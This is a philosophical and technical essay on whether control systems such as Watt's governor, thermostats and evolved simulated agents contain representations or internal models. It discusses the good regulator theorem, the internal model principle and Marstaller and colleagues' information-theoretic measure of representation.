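Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not amount to representation, and that in any case the two correlate only when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel grants that correlation is not enough, and relies instead on the valve's use of the angle. The arms' lag behind the speed is a harder problem for him because, as Wheeler stresses, the governor matters most when the speed is changing. Bechtel answers that a stand-in that lags is out of date and therefore partly wrong, and that representations are supposed to be capable of being wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on whose account an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if every alarm it ever gave was false. The jump from 5 to 6 radians per second fits this answer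 well, because while the arms are still at 38 degrees, the valve lets in the amount of steam that suited the old speed.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, which makes representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool". Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something that it also helps to change. A driver who looks at the speedometer and eases off the accelerator changes the speed that the needle shows, but the needle still represents that speed.

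Bechtel has the stronger argument in these exchanges, and a simple intervention would support him. If someone held the arms up at 57 degrees while the spindle was turning at 5 radians per second, the valve would close as far as it normally does at 6, and the engine would slow down. The speed therefore affects the valve only through the angle of the arms. Weinberger's work suggests caution about such experiments, because fixing a variable by hand can destroy the feedback that a control system depends on. While someone is holding the arms, their angle no longer depends on the speed, so the experimenter has to show separately that it normally does.

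Lifting the arms by hand also doesn't show whether their angle represents speed or load, because it would have the same effect in either case. If the boiler pressure is constant, the angle at which the arms settle depends on the load as reliably as on the speed. Bechtel chooses speed by appealing to what Watt built the arms to do. But if Weinberger is right that the governor's function is to match steam to demand, the same appeal could favour load.

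Haugeland's criterion, which van Gelder cited as the source of his own definition, makes Bechtel's case harder to defend. Under that criterion, a representation must stand in for something that is not present, and the flywheel is always present to the governor because it turns it. But the flywheel is not present to the valve in any form the valve could respond to. Whether a stand-in is needed therefore depends on whether one considers the whole governor or only the valve, the choice of boundaries that Harvey complained about.

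### What the equations leave out

Anthony Chemero accepts much of this but doubts that it matters. In *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000), he argues that opponents of representation conflate a claim about what exists with a claim about how to explain things, and he gives reasons to think the first claim is false. His definition of a representation has three conditions. The state must lie between a producer and a consumer that are suited to each other. It must have the function of adapting the consumer to some feature of the surroundings, even when that feature is absent. Other states of the same kind must adapt the consumer to correspondingly different conditions. The governor seems to meet all three, since the arms lie between the flywheel and the valve, and each angle above zero adjusts the valve for a different speed.

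Chemero questions what anyone gains by saying that the angle of the arms represents speed. The equations for the arms and the engine already predict everything the governor will do, so a person who has them apparently doesn't need to talk about representation.

The philosopher Karsten Nielsen answered in 2010 that the equations themselves describe the representation. As Bechtel (2011) reports, Nielsen rearranged the equation for the arms to give the speed of the engine:

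ω = (1/n) √[(d²φ/dt² + (g/l) sin φ + r (dφ/dt)) / (cos φ sin φ)]

This formula gives the right speed even when the arms have not settled. In the example of the sudden jump, the angle is 38 degrees, the arms have not begun to move, and their acceleration is 5.35. The expression under the root is then 36, which gives the correct spindle speed of 6 radians per second. The angle alone would have given 5. Bechtel considers this a much better answer to van Gelder's point about the lag than his earlier one, because the speed appears to lag only if one ignores how the arms are moving. The formula still fails when the arms hang straight down, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both zero.

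Nielsen's algebra shows that the movement of the arms carries exact information about the speed, but not that the governor uses all of it. The linkage sets the valve according to the angle alone, so the valve is equally open whether the arms are passing through 45 degrees on the way up or on the way down, even though the engine is running at different speeds. Bechtel points out that the valve is closing in one case and opening in the other, but this is only because it follows the arms. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the arms' acceleration carries information at Level 1 that the valve does not use at Level 3. Someone who knew the speed could also rearrange the same equation to find the strength of gravity, and nobody thinks that the arms represent gravity.

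Bechtel's account of why Watt put the arms there is a better answer to Chemero. An engineer replacing the arms with an electrical device would need to know that the device must vary with the engine's speed, in a form that can move the valve. The equation for the arms describes balls and hinges, which the new device would not have. Describing the arms as a stand-in for speed identifies what the two devices would have in common, although an engineer could also do this by calling both of them speed sensors.

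### From engines to brains

Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that the governor is a better model for the mind than a digital computer is, but draws the opposite lesson from it. The brain, in his view, is a collection of controllers. A controller has to carry information about whatever it regulates and use that information to regulate it, so Bechtel expects to find representations wherever there is control. (Control theorists have tried to prove a related claim, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.)

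His main example is the circadian clock, the internal mechanism by which organisms keep time. Fruit flies emerge from their pupae at dawn, and many animals tend to sleep at particular times of day. These activities keep their daily timing even when experimenters remove daylight and hold the temperature constant. In mammals the central clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small structure at the base of the brain. Destroying it eliminates an animal's daily rhythms, and transplanting one from a donor restores them.

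The clock is a much stronger case of representation than the governor. If someone disconnected the governor's spindle from the flywheel, the arms would soon drop, whatever the engine was doing. The clock, by contrast, keeps standing in for the time of day when no sign of the time is available, as Haugeland's criterion requires. It can also be wrong in a way that an observer can predict, because its natural period is only approximately 24 hours. In constant darkness, an animal whose clock has a period of 24 and a half hours would be half an hour late after one day and five hours late after ten.

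Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, questions whether the governor can be a model of cognition at all. Van Gelder had suggested that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract device mathematicians use to define computation. But Turing machines belong to a precisely defined class whose members mathematicians have proved equivalent, whereas the governor is one physical object, and nothing about it determines which other systems are relevantly similar. The governor is also not a building block, as the artificial neuron is for neural networks, and van Gelder did not claim that it was. It can therefore serve only as an analogy for cognition. Eliasmith accepts that the governor has no representations, but denies that this is a reason to think brains have none.

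Eliasmith also finds van Gelder inconsistent. Later in the same paper, van Gelder allows that dynamical models of cognition may contain representations, perhaps as attractors, the states towards which a system tends to settle. Eliasmith asks why, if the term is that broad, it should not also cover the governor. These criticisms damage van Gelder's larger ambition more than his modest claim that a device can solve a control problem without a sequence of calculations, since a single example is enough to establish that claim.

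*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about very simple systems like the governor. It suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, an analog computer that models a national economy with flowing water. Like the governor, the MONIAC is a continuous dynamical system, but explaining what it does requires mentioning that the water stands for money.

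### Pumps, sponges and firing pins

Bechtel's case rests largely on the fact that the arms link a cause to an effect. The engine's speed changes their angle, and their angle changes the valve. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that playing this kind of causal role is not enough to make a state a representation. He held that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it functions as one, in a sense recognisably related to the way maps, signs and pictures do. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

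In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, Tonneau (2011) quotes Ramsey's comparison with a theorist who claims that some organ contains a pump. When asked how it pumps, the theorist replies that it only absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so this sounds more like a sponge. Ramsey thinks neuroscientists make the same mistake when they call a cell a representation because it responds reliably to something. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, as the gun's designer intended, but it does not represent anything.

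Bechtel's account of the governor fits a gun's firing pin almost word for word, which is a serious problem for him. The trigger cannot set off the cartridge directly, so the designer added a part that passes on what the trigger has done in a form that affects the cartridge. Bechtel could reply that only controllers have representations and that a gun does not regulate anything. This would exclude the pin, but it would not explain why a part that does the same job represents something when it belongs to a feedback loop.

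Unlike the pin, the arms have many positions, each suited to a different speed. That brings them a little closer to the kind of representation Ramsey accepts, which is an internal model with the same structure as its subject. The system must also use the model in place of the subject to solve a problem. His example is a rat that finds its way through a maze with an internal map. Toto's map would also qualify. The governor never uses its arms to test what would happen at a given speed, so by Ramsey's standard they are only sensors.

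Tonneau thinks Ramsey should have gone further. Like Harvey, he asks who inside the brain could use a state as a representation, and he recommends that psychologists drop the concept of internal representation altogether.

### How would anyone recognise one?

Van Gelder, Bechtel and Ramsey could agree on every fact about how the governor moves, so further measurement would not settle their dispute. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Jason Noble raised the problem in general form: if evolution had produced a design that used internal representations, how "would we recognize it?" An evolved system also lacks a designer like Watt whose purposes an observer could consult.

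Using the governor as their practical example, Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, concluded that cognitive science had no empirical test that could answer this question unequivocally. One basic method looks for isomorphism, a strict form of structural resemblance, but they found that it lets too many things count as representations. The same problem has since come up with neural networks. They argued that if a science's core concepts allow opposite conclusions about such a simple machine, the debate over whether minds have representations is "for the sake of appearance".

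That verdict is too harsh, because the participants at least made clear which definitions the governor meets. But Haselager and colleagues were right that nobody had a test that all sides accepted, and researchers have since tried to build tests around more exact definitions. One test, developed with simulated agents that evolved to catch falling blocks, measures in bits how much information an agent's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors currently supply. If the arms count as the governor's sensor, the governor would score zero, because the angle of the arms completely determines the position of the valve. Another method reconstructs a model of the environment from the choices an agent makes when it pursues many different goals. With neural networks, researchers follow up their probes by intervening on the network, which is the equivalent of lifting the governor's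 arms.

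## Thermostats and doorstops: must a good controller contain a model?

Bechtel's view that representations turn up wherever there is control follows an older and more ambitious claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of that system. Until then, they wrote, people had treated model-making as one possible way to design a controller. A proof that it was necessary would reassure an engineer who was about to model all the traffic around an airport. It would also apply to the brain, which regulates its owner's dealings with the world for the sake of survival. They concluded that nobody could still doubt whether the brain models its environment, because "it must".

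People still cite the result in this form, although Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues against machine consciousness, grants that regulation requires internal models and gives the thermostat as an example of a device that contains one.

### What the 1970 proof shows

One example Conant and Ashby give is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come from any angle and the wind from any direction. The hunter's brain is the regulator, and its activity, the bird's flight and the gun's behaviour together determine whether the shot hits. In general, the system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible.

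Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that perform best, the simplest gives only one response to each state of the system. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, r = h(s), and this is all they mean by calling the regulator a model.

Suppose that, for one state, a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, A happens 70% of the time and B 30%, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.88 bits. If the regulator gave the first response more often, so that A happened 80% of the time, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. The original regulator was therefore not among the most successful. In a most successful regulator, all the responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. If a state has several responses, a designer can keep one and drop the others without affecting the outcomes, so that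 the regulator's response becomes a function of the state.

A regulator that kept all of those responses would be just as successful without being a model. Conant and Ashby admit this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex", so the word "every" in their title is wrong.

The mathematician John Baez reported getting stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion, so he offered his own guess at the theorem. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) makes the more serious objection that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly. A device that only received the state and passed it on would count as a model of the system. People who make models usually have to infer a system's variables or structure from incomplete information, but the proof does not require a regulator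 to do that.

A regulator can meet the theorem's standard for a model even if it never responds to the system it regulates. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that always slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest successful regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. A constant counts as a function of any variable, so by the theorem's standard the fixed putter is a model of the hole's location.

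An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. One reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that a regulator could achieve low entropy by letting the streets fill with rubbish every day. Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding an outcome steady is the hard part and that a designer can choose the level at which to hold it, but their definition of success does not include that choice.

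Wentworth found a condition under which a regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary, and is only later given a problem to solve. If every difference in what the data imply about the system would matter for at least one possible problem, the regulator cannot safely discard any of those differences. The smallest adequate summary corresponds exactly to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states. Richens and colleagues later proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals. The hunter, who faces the same problem each time, need not meet this condition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise finds the original theorem of little use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

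### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Control engineers developed a more exact idea, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. Francis and Wonham proved it for a class of systems described by linear equations. In these systems, a controller that cancels a disturbance perfectly, and keeps doing so when parts of the system change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

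Suppose an unheated room settles at the outdoor temperature of 10 degrees, each unit of heating makes it one degree warmer, and the target is 20 degrees. A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall, so, like Watt's governor under a heavy load, it needs a lasting error to keep its output up. At four units of heating per degree of shortfall, the room settles at 18 degrees, and at nine it settles at 19.

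An integral controller stores a number and supplies that many units of heat. At each step it adds half a unit to the number for every degree the room is below 20, or subtracts half a unit for every degree above. The number stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, and by then it has reached 10. If the outdoor temperature drops to 5, the room falls to 15 and the number rises to 12.5, then 13.75, and eventually 15, which brings the room back to 20. According to *Integral action*, a set of Stanford course notes, the advantage over proportional control is that a constant disturbance has no lasting effect.

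The internal model here is the stored number's tendency to stay the same when there is no error. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, write it as the equation dθ/dt = 0, which can generate any constant signal. A constant outdoor temperature obeys the same equation. The controller is therefore a world model in two senses, since its equation correctly describes the disturbance as constant and its stored number matches the disturbance's current size.

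This model is wrong if the disturbance follows a different rule. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by one degree at every step. To keep up, the stored number has to rise by one unit per step, which happens only if the room stays two degrees too cold. To cancel a regular daily cycle perfectly, the controller would need an internal oscillator with exactly the right period. Sepulchre and colleagues consider exact calibration unrealistic in a variable environment. Integral control needs no calibration, and they credit it with most of the principle's success in industry.

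Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that also covers nonlinear systems. It has four main assumptions:

- From any starting point, the whole system settles into behaviour that the outside world determines.
- Once it has settled, regulation is perfect.
- The outside world affects the controller only through errors, so that when there is no error, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
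- The controller's states over time reveal what state the outside world is in.

Each state of the outside world therefore has its own counterpart in the controller, and the counterparts occur in the same order as the states themselves.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question two conditions behind results of this kind. The usual proofs require that the controller run by itself once it is on target, but a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise. The proofs also require that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the system as a whole, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. They add that the "model" in the theorem is a mapping between an engineer's descriptions of two systems, and that this mapping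 need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

Thobani argues that such mappings are too easy to find. His example is the suspension spring of a bicycle on uneven ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length matches the ground's height at every moment, and Thobani shows that the bicycle can meet all four assumptions. But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it. No one could use the spring to work out how the ground would change if the bicycle were somewhere else. Thobani thinks a model must make predictions that an agent can use.

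The integral controller does better than the spring. If its thermometer failed and always showed an error of zero, the controller would keep supplying ten units of heat, which would still cancel the cold outside. If an engineer changed the stored number to 12, the room would warm to 22 degrees before the feedback corrected it. The number therefore stands in for something the controller does not sense, and it guides what the controller does. It is harder to say what the number stands for, because it tracks the total cooling and cannot separate the causes. An outdoor temperature of 12 degrees and an open window that cools the room by another two would also produce a stored number of 10.

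### Coupled machines

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (August 2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues changed what it means to have a model and proved a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that earlier versions had to exclude. They showed that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly.

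They describe the agent and the environment as two machines that move in steps. The agent has a set of possible states, X, and the environment has a set Y. In state x, the agent takes the action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state y′ and giving the agent's sensors a reading s. The agent then moves to a new state, u(x, s), which depends on its old state and the reading. These rules determine how each pair (x, y) leads to the next.

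The good set, G, contains the pairs that count as success. Because it consists of pairs, it can describe the goal of a thermostat that has to keep a room warm or of an animal that has to keep its own body warm. A system that starts in G may not stay there, so Virgo and colleagues also define a regulating set, R. R is a nonempty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning that every pair in R leads to a pair in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever. The agent is a good regulator if such an R exists.

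A simple thermostat, for example, is meant to keep a room at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. When it is on, the room gets one degree warmer at each step, and when it is off, one degree cooler. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches off at 21, switches on at 19, and otherwise stays as it is.

The good set contains six pairs, since the thermostat can be on or off at any of the three temperatures. Two of them lead to failure. If the thermostat is on at 21, the room goes to 22, and if it is off at 19, the room goes to 18. The other four pairs form the regulating set: (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 20) and (off, 21).

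Virgo and colleagues derive beliefs from this set by grouping the pairs by the agent's state. The belief map, ψ, assigns to each agent state x all the environment states that occur with x in the regulating set. "On" occurs with 19 and 20, so the observer reads it as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Likewise, the observer reads "off" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

| Thermostat and room | Room goes to | Thermostat | Belief before | Belief after |
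|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, 19) | 20 | stays on | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 |
| (on, 20) | 21 | switches off | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 |
| (off, 21) | 20 | stays off | 20 or 21 | 20 or 21 |
| (off, 20) | 19 | switches on | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 |

The attributed belief is true at every step, but Virgo and colleagues also require it to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heating should expect 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, that person should conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat switches off, which the observer interprets as the belief "20 or 21". This is less precise than the evidence allows but consistent with it. If the thermometer reads 20 instead, the thermostat stays on, and the belief "19 or 20" is again imprecise but consistent. The same is true when the heating has been off, where a reading of 20 leaves the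 belief at "20 or 21" and a reading of 19 changes it to "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this imprecision because a reasoner may forget details that a task does not require, but they do not let a new belief exclude a possibility that the old belief and the reading leave open.

In symbols, update(B, a, s) is the set of states the environment could now be in if it was previously in one of the states in B, the agent took action a, and the reading was s. The belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and reading s,

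update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

A consistent belief map ψ and a forward-closed set R contain the same information. By the definition of ψ, a pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is among the states the agent believes possible in state x. Suppose a pair in R leads to (x′, y′). R is forward-closed if this new pair is always in R, and ψ is consistent if y′ is always among the states the agent believes possible in x′, so the two conditions are the same.

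Goals translate in the same way. For each agent state, the good set determines which environment states count as success. Since the regulating set lies inside the good set, the agent's beliefs always imply that its goal is being met. The full theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs of this kind. The proof covers systems that move in steps without randomness. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones.

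The thermostat shows why a new theorem was useful. At 20 degrees it may be on or off, so its state is not a function of the room's current temperature. By Conant and Ashby's definition, it is therefore not a model of that temperature. It also does not meet Wonham's third assumption, because it needs the thermometer even when the room is within range. If it is on, whether it stays on depends only on the next reading.

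### The doorstop

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one state. The observer can say that the doorstop believes the door and its surroundings are in one of the states from which the door will stay open. This belief never has to change, because whatever happens next, they will still be in one of those states. Including draughts and passers-by could make the list of states long and complicated, but all the complexity would be in the description of the environment.

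Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence and affects where they look next, so the beliefs the theorem attributes to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. Many of the simple agents that researchers have built to work without models lie between the two.

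This is a large concession to the sceptic. If a doorstop has a model, learning that a robot or a brain has one in the same sense reveals almost nothing about how it works. Conant and Ashby told engineers that designing a regulator means building a model, a conclusion that Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw. Brooks could have accepted Virgo and colleagues' theorem without changing his robots.

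The thermostat scores only slightly higher than the doorstop on mutual information. As the thermostat cycles, the room is at 20 degrees half the time and at 19 and 21 a quarter of the time each, so its temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the thermostat is on leaves two equally likely temperatures, which is one bit of uncertainty. The thermostat's state therefore carries half a bit about the temperature, while the doorstop's carries none about the door. But the thermometer's latest reading gives the temperature exactly, so the thermostat's state adds no further information.

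The thermostat at least has a state that someone can change. If a person switches it off when the room is at 20, the attributed belief becomes "20 or 21", which is true, and the room stays within range. If the person switches it off at 19, the same belief is false, and the room falls to 18. False beliefs accompany failure, as they should, but a sceptic can reply that this was guaranteed, because the beliefs came from a list of the combinations that lead to success. The sceptic could also call "on" an instruction to heat the room rather than a belief about its temperature, and predict the same behaviour. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

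### What the observer chooses

Harvey had argued that an internal state represents something only relative to the way an observer divides up a system. Virgo and colleagues give that claim a mathematical form. Before anyone can attribute beliefs, an observer has to make three choices:

- which part of the world is the agent, and where its boundary lies;
- what the agent is trying to do, which determines the good set;
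- how the agent is to be understood as doing it, which determines the regulating set.

The observer can also choose a model that differs from the real environment. Suppose the boiler breaks, and the room cools from 20 to 19 and then to 18 even though the thermostat stays on. An observer who still interprets the thermostat by the rules of a working boiler will say that it wrongly believes the room is at 19 or 20. If the observer uses the rules of the broken boiler instead, there is no regulating set, and the theorem gives no grounds for attributing beliefs that serve the goal. Whether the thermostat is mistaken therefore depends on which environment the observer takes it to be designed for.

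Virgo and colleagues present this as a way of formalising Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. A person can work from its physical make-up, or assume that it will do what it was designed to do. The third way, the intentional stance, is to credit it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and expect it to act rationally on them. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace the currents in its circuits, but can expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. In "True Believers", he argued that people first find that the strategy works on a system, and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. The theorem likewise starts from successful regulation and derives beliefs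 from it.

Critics took this to mean that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the details. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict where it will be after 400 steps without calculating every cell at every step. People may disagree about which patterns are worth tracking, and some may accept more errors for a simpler description, but someone who expects gliders on a grid that has none will make bad predictions.

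Similarly, a thermostat's behavior limits which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to it. The claim that its goal is to keep the room at 19 or 20 is false, because the loop always passes through 21 and so no regulating set exists. Now suppose an observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 and "off" as the belief that it is at 21. Anyone can check that this belief map is inconsistent. The thermostat stays on when it heats the room from 19 to 20, but a reasoner who had just read 20 on the thermometer could not still believe the room was at 19.

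The attribution therefore depends on the observer without being arbitrary, because once an observer has fixed the boundary, the goal and the environment's rules, the facts determine which belief maps are consistent. With this thermostat, the observer has no third choice to make either, since the four pairs form a single loop and no smaller or larger set would do. The first two choices remain open, and they matter more than a choice of temperature units, because Celsius readings can be translated into Fahrenheit but "it is trying to keep the room warm" can't be translated into "it is trying to keep the boiler busy".

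Dennett's test also separates cases that the theorem treats alike. Describing the thermostat's beliefs takes about as many words as stating its switching rule and predicts nothing more. Describing the doorstop's belief takes more words than saying that it is heavy. Saying that the detective suspects the butler replaces a great deal of detail about the brain and predicts whom the detective will question next. The theorem does not measure this difference. Virgo and colleagues suggest that researchers could score rival interpretations numerically, study all possible interpretations together, or give priority to goals such as an organism's own survival.

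## Simulated agents evolved to catch falling blocks: measuring representation in bits

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) studied a simulated agent that evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its fourteen neurons give an observer more internal states to examine than a thermostat has. Beer worked out in detail how the agent tells the two shapes apart, and doubted that any of its neurons represent them. Other researchers later adapted the task, proposed a way to measure representation in bits, and concluded that their own agents had evolved representations.

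### Circles and diamonds

Beer's agent moves left and right along a line while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time. Seven rays fan out upwards from its body, and each gives a stronger signal when the object it touches is closer. Seven sensory neurons pass these signals to five interneurons, which also affect one another and drive two motor neurons. All the neurons respond to their inputs gradually. An evolutionary algorithm set the strengths of the connections by varying them at random and keeping the variants that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials that guided its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

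The agent first centres any object in its view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent comes to rest, whereas if it is a diamond, they end in a long move away. The agent tells the two apart mainly by width. The circles are 30 units across and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units.

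To explain this, Beer calculated how the agent would end up moving if the object stopped at each possible place in its view. In some places the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and in a central region it would stop. Because the neurons lag behind their inputs, the agent keeps overshooting the middle, which produces the sweeps. Under a circle, it eventually enters the central region slowly enough to stay there. A wider object enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so under a diamond it usually leaves before it can settle. From the same analysis, Beer predicted that the agent would start catching diamonds again if they were much wider than any it had met, and it did so at widths between about 48 and 55, and again from about 59.

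Beer also looked for the moment of decision by swapping a circle for a diamond partway through its fall, or the reverse. If the agent had already decided, the swap should have made no difference. After swaps at some moments, the agent carried on as if the first object were still there, but when the swap came slightly later, it responded to the new one. Its decision became stable only when its movement was nearly complete.

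Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood for width. The same interneurons were active several times in every trial, whatever the shape. Beer also rejected the argument that an agent must have representations if its behaviour depends on more than its current input. Any internal state that changes slowly enough will make an agent respond differently to the same input at different times, and physical systems generally have internal states. When Beer briefly cut one connection between two interneurons as a circle entered the central region, the agent avoided circles it would otherwise have caught. Beer took this as evidence of the connection's role in the agent's dynamics, not as evidence that anything there stands for a circle.

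Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, draw the opposite conclusion from evolved controllers. They consider a creature that has to find food with a single chemical sensor. One reading does not show where the chemical is stronger, so the creature has to compare it with an earlier reading, which takes memory. They argue that the best explanation of its success is that it represents the past concentration. Beer could agree that the creature has a memory and still call it an internal state rather than a representation.

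The choice of task may also explain some of what Beer found. Beer concedes that the object is always in view, so the task is not very representation-hungry. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, followed Beer's method but looked for internal states that stand in for something. Mirolli found none in a first categorisation task, but agents with no internal states at all could also do that task well. When Mirolli made the task more demanding, the agents' internal states qualified as representations.

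### Small blocks, large blocks and a blind spot

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) made it harder for an agent to rely on its sensors. The agent's world is a 20-by-20 grid, and anything that leaves one side comes back on the other. The agent sits on the bottom row and can move one square left or right at each step. It has two upward-looking sensors on its left and two on its right, with a blind spot two squares wide between them. Each sensor detects only whether there is a block above it.

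The agent has to catch small blocks, which are two squares wide, and avoid large ones, which are four. At each step a block moves one square down and one square sideways, keeping the same sideways direction throughout its fall. With 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions, there are 80 trials. Most sensor patterns don't reveal a block's size. If both left-hand sensors are on, for example, the block could be a small one directly above them or a large one that extends into the blind spot. The agent also has to work out where the block will land, but a single reading can't show which way it is moving. Marstaller and colleagues found that an agent needs memory to succeed.

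They evolved two kinds of network to control the agent, each with four sensor units, ten internal units and two motor units. The first was an artificial neural network, whose units take values between −1 and 1. The second was a Markov brain, whose units are either on or off and are connected by logic gates that each read up to four units and set up to four. A string of numbers, the genome, determines each network's connections and what they compute. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind of network. Each run started with 100 random genomes and lasted 10,000 generations, with more successful agents leaving more offspring.

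### What memory adds to the sensors

Marstaller and colleagues define representation as information about relevant features of the environment that an agent's internal states hold beyond what its sensors show. They cite Haugeland's idea of a stand-in for something absent. Their measure is

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

E is the state of the environment, S is the state of the sensors, and M is the state of the agent's internal and motor units. The first term is the uncertainty about E that remains given S, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given both S and M. R is the difference, in bits. To calculate it, the experimenters record E, S and M at every step of the 80 trials and count how often each combination occurs.

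A digital camera scores 0, however detailed its pictures are. The light on its chip completely determines the picture inside the camera, so someone who knows the state of the chip learns nothing more about the scene from the picture.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right and is now out of the sensors' view. The sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about its direction. If a unit in the agent always records the direction correctly, it removes all the uncertainty, and R is 1 bit. If the unit is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so R is about 0.53 bits.

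A world with 80 trials of 20 steps each has 1,600 possible states, and Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to distinguish them all. They scored four facts:

- whether any sensor is on;
- whether the block is to the agent's left or right;
- whether the block is small or large;
- whether it is moving left or right.

The first fact cannot add to R if the experimenters record everything at the same moment, because the sensor readings already determine it. Later experiments by the same group left this fact out.

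### What evolved

Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. None of the neural networks did, and the best got 77 of the 80 trials right. Average performance and average R rose over the generations in both kinds of network, and ended up higher in Markov brains.

Among the 200 Markov brains at the end of evolution, those with higher R tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which was not statistically significant. Only the Markov brains support Marstaller and colleagues' claim that R should predict an agent's long-term success. They suggest that neural networks form memories less easily because their units can only add up inputs and squash the total, while the logic gates in Markov brains can compute any rule.

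A second measurement gave some evidence that the Markov brains were using their memories. Marstaller and colleagues calculated how well the sensor readings at one step predicted the agent's movement at the next. In Markov brains, this predictability rose at first and then fell as the agents evolved, so something other than the latest readings was increasingly guiding the motors. Any influence from older readings would have had to pass through the internal units, since the sensors store nothing. In the neural networks, the sensors' influence increased slightly.

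In one perfect Markov brain, some units mainly carried one of the four facts and others carried several, and what a unit carried changed as the brain evolved. Most facts were spread over several units. Because every gate follows a fixed rule, the experimenters could write out the exact conditions that turn each unit on. Unit 6 is on if, at the previous step, unit 4 was off and either an outer sensor or unit 6 itself was on. It therefore keeps a record that the sensor has detected a block until unit 4 clears it. Few of the rules are this easy to read; unit 10, for example, has five alternative conditions that involve seven units. Marstaller and colleagues borrow the term "epistemically opaque" for designs like this, which people can describe completely without understanding how they work.

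They also compared the agents' internal states with the environment at earlier steps. R was higher for one step earlier than for the present, higher still for two steps earlier, and lower for three. An agent needs at least two steps to detect which way a block is moving, and then has to act quickly, which may be why it retains the most about the environment two steps earlier.

### What a high score can mean

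R can include information that an internal state doesn't have on its own. Suppose that E and M are independent coin flips and that the sensor shows only whether they differ. Neither M nor the sensor alone gives any information about E, but together they determine it, so R is 1 bit.

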